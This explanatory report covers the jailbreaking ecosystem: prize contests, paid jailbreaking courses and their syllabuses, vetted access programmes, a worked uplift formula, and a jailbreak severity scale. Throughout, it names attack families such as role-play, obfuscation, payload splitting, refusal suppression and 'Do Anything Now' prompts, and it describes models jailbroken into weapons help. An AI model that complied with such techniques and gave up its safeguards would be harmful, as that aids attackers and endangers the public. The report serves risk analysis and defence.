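Contest organizers offer prize money first, and a community grows around it. Gray Swan held its first contest in September and October 2024. It counted 631 participants, who made about 100,000 attempts to jailbreak 25 models and submitted 10,000 successful ones. They competed for shares of $40,000, or about $63 per participant. The company then opened the Arena as a permanent platform. *Gray Swan AI's Biggest AI Jailbreaking Arena Yet!* advertised a spring 2025 contest with more than $130,000 in prizes and giveaways, co-sponsored by OpenAI and supported by the UK AI Security Institute.

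The prize money has since more than doubled. In October 2026 Gray Swan launched a $300,000 contest in indirect prompt injection, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the AI company Reflection AI. Kahn reports that Gray Swan released new scenarios every week until November 2. Other security companies also run contests. CrowdStrike (2026) held a $100,000 challenge in September 2026 that was open only to adults.

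The public Arena runs models with their safeguards in place inside sandboxes, closed practice systems where an attack can't cause harm outside. Gray Swan watches for agents that might break out of them, requires a person to stay in control of each agent, and bars contestants who let one run on its own. For some work, AI companies supply models without safeguards. Gray Swan then uses private arenas, where it vets participants and has them sign nondisclosure agreements, a much stricter entry check than course sellers apply.

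About 15,000 people have joined the Arena's Discord. Anyone can join, and the top performer on the original platform was a lawyer, so Forbes' *This AI Startup’s Army Of 15,000 Hackers* is wrong to describe them all as security professionals. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* puts the figure at more than 23,000 people. Both numbers probably include many who tried a few challenges and left.

Most contestants can't be making much money. By June 2025 Gray Swan had paid out more than $370,000 in total. Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard Entertainment, was successful enough for Forbes to profile him, and he earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year, or less than $10 per challenge.

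A few contestants also get jobs. Gray Swan (2025) said that it had hired more than ten contractors and several full-time employees from the Arena, as well as interns. That is a small number for a community of thousands, but it's firmer evidence of a path to paid work than most course sellers offer. Gray Swan sells automated testing and monitoring to businesses, and its *Latest News* reports that it has raised $40 million from investors. The Arena supplies the company with new attacks and staff at a modest price.

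#### How the work has become harder

Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that in the first contest, contestants often broke open models from Chinese laboratories within minutes, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours. Now a contestant may have to build a fake website or plant an image on a forum and then get an agent to act on what it finds there. The community hasn't shrunk, but Fredrikson said keeping it engaged had taken a lot of work and that it "definitely would be shrinking" otherwise.

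Gray Swan has an interest in saying that the work is hard, because it sells help with it, but an independent test supports Fredrikson on the best-defended models. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the costs differed more than a hundredfold. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were jailbroken, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either of them for less than an estimated $14,000.

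So the work has become much harder on some models but not on others, and an influencer who wants a quick public success can still choose an easy target. The result also counts against Pliny's claim that filters are futile. A cost of $14,000 would stop most people who copy prompts from a forum, though not a government or a well-funded criminal group.

#### The beginner path

As the contests became more technical, Gray Swan began to train its own contestants. In June 2025 it started Proving Ground, a series of weekly challenges in jailbreaking, prompt injection and manipulating agents. Participants built a public profile of their results. The company said at the time that this wasn't a course or a certification. The redesigned Arena of October 2026 added the training certificates, and its beginners' challenges run even between the big contests. Fredrikson called it "a more gradual almost educational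 path".

Gray Swan has therefore become somewhat more like the course sellers, although its beginners still learn mainly by attacking models. It also makes similar claims for its credentials. McDermott, in *Proving Ground*, quoted an unnamed member of the Discord who said that companies recognise and respect the credentials, but this is weak evidence. A profile that lists the models a person has broken, under rules that Gray Swan enforces, would give an employer more information than most certificates.

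Automated attackers like OpenAI's may reduce the demand for beginners. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) calls current approaches to red teaming a bottleneck because they don't scale. OpenAI co-sponsored the Arena contest in 2025 but isn't among the four sponsors that Kahn names for 2026, though there could be many reasons for that. The other companies paid for the largest prize pool yet, so they evidently still think that people find things their machines miss.

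### Why people do it

The most systematic research on motives predates most of this money. In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed dozens of people from varied backgrounds about how and why they attacked language models. Based on the interviews, they defined the activity as a manual, non-malicious search for a model's limits. Their definition also includes heavy dependence on other people's work and an "alchemist mindset".

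Pliny fits this description well. Latent Space's hosts summarise Pliny's view of jailbreaking as 99% intuition and "bonding" with the model, which sounds a lot like alchemy. The Discord and the Reddit forum fit the part about teamwork. Bettridge, who had never been a great supporter of AI, started for fun and told Forbes that it was sometimes funny just to see a model fail. Bettridge recognised the importance of testing only later. Jenna Burrell suggested to Metz that jailbreaks also give people a sense of control over a new technology.

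Inie and colleagues made the absence of malice part of their definition, so their study can't show what proportion of all jailbreakers mean harm. People who use jailbreaks for crime are also unlikely to volunteer for an interview about it. The study does show that there is a community whose members attack models mainly out of curiosity, which matches what the best-known jailbreakers say about themselves.

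Curiosity also explains why so many people work for so little money. A contestant who earns less than $10 per challenge presumably enjoys it. Companies can get a lot of testing cheaply from such people but can't count on them to keep quiet, because many also want to show others what they found.

### What attention and prizes reward

Jailbreakers on social media attract followers by being the first to publish a startling jailbreak. Pliny would have gained no followers by sending OpenAI a report on the afternoon of GPT-4o's release, and waiting a month for a fix would have let somebody else post first. Audiences also favour shocking examples, so a recipe for an illegal drug makes a better screenshot than a subtle flaw in how an agent handles email, even if the email flaw puts more people at risk.

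Prizes encourage people to report privately. The sponsor pays for results it can verify, whether or not they would interest the public, and a contestant who publishes a technique during a contest lets rivals use it. Organisers can also choose what kind of work to reward. One contest at the DEF CON hacking conference favoured people who could document problems properly, because judges assessed written reports of flaws in an open language model called OLMo. A winner described the contest in an article for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

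Contest organisers can also recreate some of the incentives of social media. Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest paid participants for speed and quantity, and improved their chances of winning a laptop if they invited friends. Paying for speed may help sponsors learn about flaws sooner, but paying for quantity can lead participants to submit many small variations on one trick. Gray Swan now says it encourages participants to find new techniques, which should be more useful to sponsors.

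Once a contest ends, a winner can also publish the technique, gain followers and perhaps sell a lesson in it, unless the rules forbid this. Nondisclosure agreements prevent it, but they deter people like Pliny, who want outsiders to be able to study the data. A sponsor that insists on secrecy may therefore lose some of the most capable attackers to platforms that reward publication.

Someone who sells a course has less need to publish anything new. McCarthy's students practise on McCarthy's own model, so the lessons still work after OpenAI or Anthropic fixes a flaw, and McCarthy loses nothing by reporting a new jailbreak privately. But a teacher without a degree or an employer in the field needs a reputation to attract the first students, and the quickest way to get one is still to break a famous model in public.

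## What the lessons contain and how teachers limit them

Pliny's followers get finished prompts. A course can teach much less than that, or something that stays useful for much longer. Teachers can also limit where students practise, what they try to make a model produce and who can enrol, though most sellers use only some of these limits.

### Four levels of detail

A teacher can explain an attack at four levels of detail: why the weakness exists, which types of techniques exploit it, a template students can reuse, and a prompt that works today on a named product.

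Teaching why the weakness exists mostly helps defenders. A developer who learns that a language model can't reliably tell instructions from data has good reason to limit what the model can access. An attacker learns that an attempt might succeed but learns little about what to type. Some people could work that out, for example from Ye and colleagues' evidence that a text's style can mislead a model about who wrote it.

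Learn Prompting bases its families of techniques on a catalogue from the first HackAPrompt contest, and most other courses cover similar ones. In role-play and storytelling, the attacker puts a request inside a fiction. Obfuscation disguises the wording so that filters don't recognise it. Payload splitting divides a request into pieces that look harmless separately, and refusal suppression discourages the model from declining in its usual way. Context switching draws the model away from the task its developer set. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker approaches the goal gradually over a conversation. Someone who knows these families can spot an attack in a chatbot's logs and plan a test that covers several kinds. They can also start experimenting, but against a well-defended model they will probably fail many times before an attack works.

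A template is a pattern that students can fill in for different requests and adapt to different models. McCarthy's free lesson in July taught something close to this, guiding students through building an original, "immersive" jailbreak around a persona. After a lesson like that, students can write their own prompts without waiting for someone to post one, and rewrite them when a company blocks them. Professional testers need the same ability, so this is the hardest level for a teacher to judge.

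A working prompt, such as Pliny's copy-and-paste jailbreak for GPT-4o, takes almost no skill to use. Someone who pastes it can misuse the product at once but is stuck when the prompt stops working. The prompt also teaches a defender little except that the flaw exists, which the product's maker needs to know but a class usually doesn't.

Another Learn Prompting page for its *AI Red Teaming, Prompt Hacking, & AI Security Masterclass* gives two results from the 2025 test of 12 published defences. Reused jailbreaks succeeded about 20% of the time, while human attackers who could adapt broke all 40 of the study's challenges. The human attackers came from the HackAPrompt community, so beginners who had just taken a course would presumably do worse. Still, the gap suggests that teaching people to adapt an attack could help a persistent attacker more than giving them a list of prompts, even though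 the list is more detailed and looks more alarming.

Most paid courses seem to teach the families of techniques and give students enough practice to develop their own templates. Sidana tells buyers they will learn to "reliably bypass" a model's guardrails, which is more ambitious than a survey of techniques. The practice target also matters. Kerr's course *The Dark Side of AI*, on the training site Zero to Mastery, includes tests on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and other models. A student who succeeds in such a test leaves with a prompt that works on a named product, even if the lecture didn't provide one.

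### Two syllabuses compared

*Attacking AI* is a security trainer's live two-day course, held in September 2026. It requires intermediate knowledge of cybersecurity, and the last of its 12 modules teaches a testing method from a company called Arcanum. Learn Prompting's masterclass has four parts and draws heavily on Schulhoff's contest. The two courses teach many of the same attacks in different settings.

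The first three modules of *Attacking AI* cover how businesses use AI, how they build it into other systems, and how to work out what could go wrong in a particular company. They also cover ordinary software flaws, such as weak login checks. In Part 1, Learn Prompting explains how AI security differs from traditional security, but students also start their first attack project.

Modules 4 and 5 of *Attacking AI* cover prompt injection and jailbreaking. They include a practical exercise on injection and a review of well-known jailbreaks of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In Part 2 of Learn Prompting's course, students work through the contest's techniques and then try its original challenges.

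Module 6 of *Attacking AI* covers the limits of ethical hacking, privacy law and how to disclose a flaw responsibly. Learn Prompting has no equivalent among its 14 videos, although its written notes discuss compliance. The course also tells students to agree in advance on what they may test and to record results so that the system's owner can reproduce them. These habits are useful, but they don't cover whom to tell about a flaw in somebody else's product.

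Modules 7 to 10 of *Attacking AI* cover testing methods, attacks on applications built around a model, two public catalogues of AI threats and new research. They overlap with Learn Prompting's Part 4, on automated attacks, indirect injection and ways to measure success.

Module 11 of *Attacking AI* covers defence, including what to do after an attack has succeeded. Part 3 of Learn Prompting's course, "Defending Gen AI Systems", has a 53-minute lecture on defensive prompts, safety training and detectors. The rest of Part 3 is less about defence than its title suggests. Its project is another attack exercise, and one of its guest lectures covers the latest red teaming.

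For comparison, a third course, TCM Security's *AI Hacking 101*, has 48 short lessons that last about six hours and 40 minutes in total. The shares below come from sorting every lesson or module by its title and description. They are shares of video time for Learn Prompting and TCM Security. *Attacking AI* lists no module times, so each module counts equally. "Attack" includes testing methods, automated attacks and recorded solutions to attack projects.

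| Course | Basis of the count | Attack | Defence | Reporting, ethics and law | Background and setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn Prompting | 704 minutes | 73% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| *Attacking AI* | 12 modules | 50% | 8% | 8% | 33% |
| TCM Security | 399 minutes | 67% | 0% | 5% | 28% |

This method is crude, because a lesson with "attack" in its title may include ten minutes on fixes. The injection exercise in *Attacking AI* includes a discussion of defences, and counting the syllabus's 40 topic lines instead of its modules raises the share for defence to about an eighth. Counting all of Learn Prompting's Part 3 as defence would raise that course's share to 28%, which is clearly too generous. TCM Security also expects students to be able to recommend fixes by the end, though none of its lesson titles mentions them. But videos make up less than half of Learn Prompting's 25 hours, and students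 spend some of the rest on three projects in which they attack models. These courses probably give between half and three quarters of their time to attack and roughly a tenth to defence.

Courses in attacking AI unsurprisingly focus on attacks. Their thin coverage of reporting flaws is harder to justify, because any student who goes on to find a real flaw will have to decide what to do with it. TCM Security's lesson on ethics lasts less than five minutes, and a longer lesson appears to cover the rules for testing the company's practice chatbot.

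McCarthy's full course would make the best comparison, but McCarthy has outlined only the first module, on the anatomy of a prompt. None of the five learning goals covers defence, reporting or law. McCarthy promises to show students how to use jailbreaking "wisely", though, so the lessons may cover more of this than the outline does.

Several teachers leave defence until the end. HackerDNA, a hacking practice site, made it the last of ten chapters, and Sidana's description also ends with it. Many people quit online courses partway through, and those who quit these will have learned some attacks but no defences. Hack The Box's prompt injection module is better balanced, since defences are one of its four main topics and students must finish all the exercises to get full credit.

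### Practice models and harmless targets

Teachers most commonly limit lessons by having students attack a practice model that belongs to the teacher or the student. McCarthy's "breakeasy-bot" is an open-source model inside a web app, with difficulty settings that rise as the student improves. TCM Security's students attack a deliberately vulnerable company chatbot that can search internal documents, and they can run it on their own computers. HackerDNA has students take a refusal from their own bot and measure how often each technique gets past it.

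A closed system protects outsiders during the lesson. A student who makes a mistake can't leak a real customer's records, and a company doesn't face a whole class attacking its product. Not every course takes this precaution. The injection exercise in *Attacking AI* uses public models as well as custom ones.

Sandboxes for AI agents also need to be tested for ways to escape. Kahn reports that Gray Swan attacks its own simulated environments and has outside firms do the same. A small training company may not be able to afford that, though a simple chatbot with no internet access needs much less protection than an agent.

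Students can use what they learn in a sandbox against real systems. *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a September 2026 CyberScoop podcast episode, describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open models and that then worked directly on leading systems. Jailbreaks don't always transfer this way, and a student who beats a teacher's bot may fail against the models that did best in FAR.AI's test. But many products are easier targets, and a good teacher will want the skill to carry over, since employers have no use for a tester who can only break the practice bot.

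Exercises in Learn Prompting's playground may be even closer to real attacks. The company describes the playground as a controlled environment but also tells students they will attack "real AI systems". If the exercises run on ordinary commercial models, students are already practising on much the same systems the public uses.

Teachers can also choose what counts as a win. Notebookcheck describes a popular online game in which players try to talk a chatbot named Gandalf into revealing a password, over seven levels with increasing defences. The password is worthless, so players learn nothing dangerous and can share screenshots of it safely. The teacher can also check a password automatically, without having to judge whether prohibited chemistry instructions are correct.

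A player who learns a technique in the password game could try it on a more dangerous request, but it is uncertain how well it would work. A developer can tell a chatbot to keep a password secret with one line of instructions, whereas companies train their models to refuse help with weapons and often add separate filters. Winning the game is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that someone can cause harm or test the safeguards that matter most.

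This may be why some courses use more serious targets. Learn Prompting's third project is called the CBRNE track, short for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, and includes a 53-minute video of solutions. The course description doesn't specify what answers students have to obtain. Harmless stand-ins would be especially valuable here, because a full solution to a real weapons question would be dangerous in itself, and anyone who can pay can take the course.

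### Old techniques, delays and reporting

A teacher who wants to avoid spreading an attack that still works can use one that companies have already blocked. The "Do Anything Now" prompts are the obvious choice because they illustrate both how role-play works and how companies responded to it. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, found that these prompts had become less successful when it tested a range of AI products in early 2025.

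But the same tests show that "retired" techniques may still work. Storytelling, a close relative of the old prompts, still worked particularly well, and one app was still open to a known attack for extracting a model's training data. Companies fix flaws at different speeds, and nobody can update every copy of an open model already downloaded. A teacher would have to test an old technique on many products before calling it safe, and even then a student might revive it by changing some words, as Shen and colleagues did in 2023.

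Old material is also harder to sell. McCarthy advertises that jailbreaks are "way past" the days of "Do Anything Now", and *Attacking AI* gives its "cutting-edge content" as a reason for refusing refunds. Few sellers will therefore want to wait before teaching something new, although a delay gives the maker of a product time to fix a flaw before a class learns it, provided that somebody has told the maker. For an earlier live class, Schulhoff promised students research that Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, hadn't yet published on his own blog. Rehberger may well have reported the flaws to the companies first, in which case the early lesson probably did little harm, but buyers couldn't tell from the advertisement whether he had.

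Delay works poorly for flaws that nobody can fully fix. A company can block one version of a prompt injection in a few weeks, but the underlying weakness will remain when the delay ends. For these flaws, a teacher might do better to leave out the details that make the attack easy to copy and explain how to reduce the damage.

A reporting duty would require students to tell a product's maker about any working attack they find. It could turn a large class into a useful source of warnings, and it would teach beginners what professionals do. It would be hard to enforce, because a teacher usually can't see what students do at home, and somebody who wants to keep an attack for later use won't mention it. Students who practise only on the teacher's bot may also finish the course without ever writing to a company. An exercise in which they report a planted flaw would easily fix that.

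### Checking who gets in

The weakest entry check is a request that students have good intentions. Learn Prompting labels *Intro to Prompt Hacking*, its course for absolute beginners, "Ethical testing only". Honest students can see from this what the company expects, and it could make it harder for someone to claim later that they misunderstood, but anyone can enrol and ignore it.

Gray Swan bases its checks on what people can access, and requires vetting and nondisclosure agreements only for the private arenas, where a model may have no safeguards. That seems sensible, because such a model can give dangerous help even to someone with no jailbreaking skill.

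A nondisclosure agreement deters people from publishing what they find and gives the company grounds to sue if they do. It works best with a small group whose real names the company knows. It can't stop participants from using what they have learned about attacking models in general, and by the time a company discovers a leak, the technique may have spread widely. Keeping a course secret would be even harder. *Attacking AI* sends recordings to its students and shares chat channels with another course, so many people could leak the material.

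#### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

The most thorough vetting in this area controls access to AI models rather than to lessons. OpenAI's ordinary models block many requests about hacking, including some from professionals who defend computer systems. Trusted Access for Cyber, now part of Daybreak, gives approved users models that refuse fewer requests. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* describes the launch of two tiers. Daybreak Blue is the starting point for most defenders, and Daybreak Red gives access to more powerful and specialised models.

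An individual who wants access needs a paid plan, extra account security and a physical security key, a small device used to sign in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI also checks a government ID and runs "know your customer" checks like those banks use. OpenAI turns away anyone under 18. Organisations apply separately and may have to describe their security work and what they want the models for. OpenAI reviews each request and says approval isn't automatic.

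Approved users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They can't resell their access or extend it to outsiders, so a teacher couldn't join the programme and share the models with a class. The models also keep some safeguards, and OpenAI may refuse a request that looks too risky or send it to a different model.

Each of these checks has a gap. A government ID shows who someone is but not what they plan to do. A security key keeps thieves out of an account but doesn't stop its owner from misusing it. The permission rule depends largely on users telling the truth about whose system they are testing. In its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI acknowledges that it doesn't expect the measures to prevent all misuse.

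The checks can also go wrong. By November 2026 OpenAI had found a technical fault in its verification process and removed Daybreak Blue access from the affected accounts. It apologised and told those users to apply again, but it didn't explain the fault or say whether anyone had wrongly been given access. A small course seller that tried to inspect passports would have fewer resources than OpenAI, so it would probably make similar mistakes, and it would also have to store many sensitive documents.

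Strict vetting also shuts out people who might become good defenders. Teenagers can't join the programme, nor can people in regions where OpenAI doesn't offer it. The Melbourne lawyer who topped Gray Swan's rankings might have struggled to give a professional reason for wanting access. These exclusions are easier to accept for a powerful hacking model than for an introductory class.

A course seller that copied OpenAI would also be unable to take back what it had taught a student who broke the rules, even if it closed the student's account and shut down the practice bot. When OpenAI withdraws a user's access, the user loses the model's help.

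## How much misuse a taught technique adds

A jailbreaking lesson does harm only if somebody misuses it, and some of the people who misuse it would have managed without it. The added harm depends on uplift, meaning how much more an attacker can do with a technique than without it. Nobody seems to have measured the uplift from a jailbreaking course, but there is some evidence on most of the factors that determine it, and simple arithmetic shows which of them matter most.

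### A worked example with invented numbers

The harm that a lesson adds is roughly the product of five factors:

added harm = learners × share who mean harm × share of those who could not have learned it elsewhere × chance that it still works × damage per success

Suppose 1,000 people take a course. (Every number in this example is invented.) One percent of them mean harm, which makes 10 people. A tenth of those could not have learned the technique anywhere else, which leaves one. That person tries the technique once, with a 20% chance that it works, and a success does $50,000 of damage. The expected added harm is

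1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × $50,000 = $10,000

or $10 per student.

The factors multiply, so doubling any one of them doubles the result, but they differ in how much they can vary. The table changes one factor at a time and holds the other four fixed. Its ranges are also invented, although the range for learners runs from the size of a small paid course to close to the size of McCarthy's old Reddit forum.

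| Factor | Low value | Added harm | High value | Added harm | High result ÷ low result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | 300 | $3,000 | 200,000 | $2,000,000 | 667 |
| Share who mean harm | 0.1% | $1,000 | 5% | $50,000 | 50 |
| Share who could not have learned it elsewhere | 1% | $1,000 | 50% | $50,000 | 50 |
| Chance that it still works | 1% | $500 | 90% | $45,000 | 90 |
| Damage per success | $100 | $20 | $10,000,000 | $2,000,000 | 100,000 |

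How much misuse a taught technique adds depends by far the most on the damage each successful use does. A technique that produces rude songs and one that helps with extortion differ more in damage than any two courses could differ in size. The number of learners matters second most, and it's the main difference between a paid class and a jailbreak that spreads on social media.

The formula wrongly treats the factors as independent. Suppose nine of the ten malicious students are experienced criminals who could have learned the technique elsewhere, and each would do $55,000 of damage. The tenth is a beginner who needs the course and would do only $5,000. The average is still $50,000, but the course is responsible only for the beginner, so the added harm falls from $10,000 to $1,000. The formula would instead underestimate the added harm if the people who most need lessons were also the most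 dangerous.

A popular technique can also stop working sooner, since the company that can block a jailbreak will probably learn of it once 200,000 people have seen it. And one student can build a tool that thousands of people use without taking a lesson, so a count of students could greatly underestimate how many people use the technique.

### How many learners mean harm

The number of learners is the easiest factor to estimate, and the biggest jailbreaking communities have been far larger than any paid class.

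Estimates of what share of people learning to jailbreak mean harm are mostly guesswork. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), a guide from the AI data company Scale AI, states that most people who ask AI models for security help are defenders. The same may not be true of people who want to learn jailbreaking.

Demand for AI without restrictions is large. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) cites a count of 6,644 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose publishers labelled them "uncensored" or something similar. People downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days. Downloads overstate the number of users, because one person or program can download a model many times. Most of this demand probably isn't criminal, and the hobbyists who used jailbreaks for Hemingway imitations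 would be likely users of such models.

Paid courses may attract a smaller share of malicious people than free, anonymous forums. Somebody planning a crime has little reason to pay $1,199 with a card in their own name if a free guide is enough. This is only an inference from incentives, and no seller has published anything that would test it.

### What people can get without a lesson

In 2023 a jailbreaking course could save a determined student some searching, but it could hardly help them do anything they couldn't manage without it. The prompts that Shen and colleagues collected and sorted into 131 groups of similar prompts were already public. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, uses a "Do Anything Now" prompt from that study to illustrate a period when language models were trivial to jailbreak.

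The best models are much harder to jailbreak now, but people still publish material that helps. In the July 2026 test described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's testers took about 15 minutes to find some of the building blocks for their attacks in public sources. Criminals also teach each other. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) describes offers of Claude jailbreaks on Telegram. On a dark web forum, a Russian-speaking user claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) one day after the model's release.

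Such claims may be false, since Fable 5 withstood FAR.AI's attacks the following month. A beginner on a criminal forum can't easily tell a real technique from a boast or a scam, whereas a reputable course offers material that somebody has tested. So reliability may be part of what a course adds.

People who only want answers can also avoid jailbreaking. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* explains that anyone can download an uncensored model and run it at home with free software. Larger models usually give better results but need more powerful computers, so a home model can write a phishing email but may not replace a leading company's model for tasks that only the best models can do. Jailbreaking lessons add the most misuse where only a strong model can help, and strong models are generally the hardest to jailbreak.

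The common argument that criminals already have uncensored models applies to jailbreaks but not to indirect prompt injection. An attacker who wants an AI agent to forward its owner's email has to fool that particular agent, and having an uncensored model doesn't give the attacker access to anyone's inbox. A paid course on injection may still add little, because there are free lessons on it too, including PortSwigger's.

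The formula also oversimplifies this factor by basing it on whether a person could have learned the technique elsewhere at all. Most people could have, eventually. But a course with a practice bot and a teacher who answers questions might shorten six months of trial and error to a weekend, and some people would have given up before the six months were over. Those people belong in the count even though everything they learned was free online.

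### How long a technique keeps working

A company that runs its own model can block a known technique quickly. Anthropic had a new classifier for the Amazon researchers' technique ready by June 30, 2026, 18 days after the US government imposed export controls because of that technique. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, confirmed that the classifier works. This is probably close to the best case, since few jailbreaks get so much attention, and the classifier addressed only one technique.

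Companies can also act on each other's discoveries. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in March 2025 to share information about flaws, including jailbreaks, according to its *FMF Information Sharing*. In principle, a company could block a technique posted against a competitor's model before anyone tries it on its own model.

Developers fix jailbreaks unevenly. A jailbreak that got ChatGPT to make graphic sexual and violent images also worked on Grok, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). The prompt was fairly simple and never explicitly asked for such images. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, has reported flaws to many developers. He writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that they listen, but dispute the severity, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee to act at all.

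Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the clearest exception, because old copies stay in use and even a new version may not fix a known flaw. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that when FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, in May 2026, a public jailbreak written for its predecessor worked unchanged. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including chemical and biological weapons. A student who learned that jailbreak in a 2025 course could have kept using it.

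Open-weight models also comply with harmful requests more often to begin with. Oathout and colleagues' guide describes a test with 1,849 requests for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave harmful help 44% of the time. Every closed model from a leading company stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%.

Gray Swan publishes the chance that one attempt will break a model's safeguards. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 1.4% for requests about chemical weapons and Gemini 4 Neon a rate of 5.7%, both from November 2026. These rates look low, but an attacker can try again. If p is the chance of success on one attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

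1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 5.7% chance of success on each one would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts, while at 1.4% it would take 50. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that has refused one version of a trick will tend to refuse the next, and a company may close the account long before the fiftieth try. Gray Swan also gets attacks for its tests from its public contests, so a beginner would probably do worse.

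Weaker techniques also still work. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduced a test that compares a model's safety under normal conditions and under jailbreak attack, and 35 of 39 text models got lower grades under attack. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* launched a safety index that partly measures whether refusals hold against common techniques. Measuring this would have little point if every company had blocked those techniques.

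Whether a taught technique still works depends mostly on the target model. Finding a reliable jailbreak for the weakest model in FAR.AI's test cost an estimated $58. A technique that no longer works on Claude may still work on a model that thousands of smaller companies have built into their products.

### How good the answers are

A model can still give a wrong answer after a jailbreak gets past its refusal. Researchers can't easily check jailbroken answers about weapons, because they would have to check whether the weapons work. *The Jailbreak Tax*, a paper presented at a machine learning conference in 2025, instead used harmless subjects such as mathematics and biology. The researchers took models that could already answer questions in these subjects, made them refuse those questions, and then used jailbreaks to get answers again. They then compared the scores of the jailbroken answers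 with the models' original scores.

"The Jailbreak Tax: How Useful Are Your Jailbreak Outputs?" reports tests of eight jailbreaks on five sets of questions. Jailbroken answers were consistently worse, a loss the paper calls the jailbreak tax. In mathematics, every jailbreak got past the refusals, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. A screenshot of the model complying would have looked like a complete success in every case.

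A loss of accuracy matters most when a plan has many steps and the attacker can't check them. In a hypothetical ten-step plan, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time gets the whole plan right about 60% of the time. At 70% per step, that falls to less than 3%. An expert could spot and correct the errors, but also needs the model less. These compounding errors are a good reason to doubt that someone with a jailbreak and no training in chemistry could make a chemical weapon.

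The study is less reassuring about hacking, because people can often tell at once whether code works, and an AI agent can run it, read the error message and try again. Oathout and colleagues therefore advise testing models as agents that write and run code, and having experts judge whether the result is dangerous. The 92% figure is also the worst result in the study, not the average, and comes from models now well over a year old. Somebody who has practised on many models might also choose a jailbreak that degrades the answers less, though no one has tested whether courses teach this.

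### Rating how bad a jailbreak is

Damage is the most important factor in the formula and also the hardest to estimate in dollars. In mid-2026, after the dispute that had shut down Fable 5, Anthropic proposed using a severity scale instead. It drafted the scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), with companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

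The level comes from adding up scores on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for expert-level results, or for help that significantly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth** is how many different attacks or targets the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
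- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted person keeps secret gets zero.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, no matter how well known it is. Otherwise, the total score sets the minimum level. Assessors can raise that level, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon, but they can't lower it.

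Adding scores is consistent with a formula that multiplies because the levels rise by multiples, as on the Richter scale. Adding points on such a scale amounts to multiplying the quantities behind them. The rule about zero capability gain has the same effect as a zero in the formula.

Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then would have been severe, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found it. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. According to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), Anthropic's examples range from CJS-0, for SQL injection taken from common tutorials, to CJS-4, for a publicly shared prompt that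 disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

#### Two hypothetical lessons

Suppose Lesson A teaches a role-play that gets a chatbot to explain a website attack covered in any security textbook. Lesson B teaches a technique that gets a leading model to do expert-level work on many kinds of cyberattack. A researcher discovered this technique after months of work and has told only the model's maker.

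| Axis | Lesson A, private or taught | Lesson B, private | Lesson B, taught to anyone who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, so scoring stops | High | High |
| Breadth | Not needed | High | High |
| Ease of weaponization | Not needed | Low, if it takes skilled prompting and many retries | Low, or high if the teacher supplies a template |
| Discoverability | Not needed | Zero | Full, or close to it |

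Lesson A stays at CJS-0 even if it is taught to a million students. Teaching Lesson B raises its discoverability from the bottom of the axis to about the top. If the teacher has also refined the technique so that it works on the first try, it scores higher on a second axis and starts to look like Anthropic's example of a CJS-4. The teaching accounts for all the extra severity, because the model is no more capable than before.

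A class limited to a few vetted employees would fall in between, depending on how likely one of them was to leak the technique. Waiting until the company had fixed the flaw would help much more, because the technique would then give little or no capability gain on that model.

Because the scale rates techniques, it is a poor measure of courses that mainly teach skill. A student who learns to invent new jailbreaks may produce several serious ones, but nobody can score those until they exist. A course in adapting attacks could therefore be rated safer than a list of old prompts.

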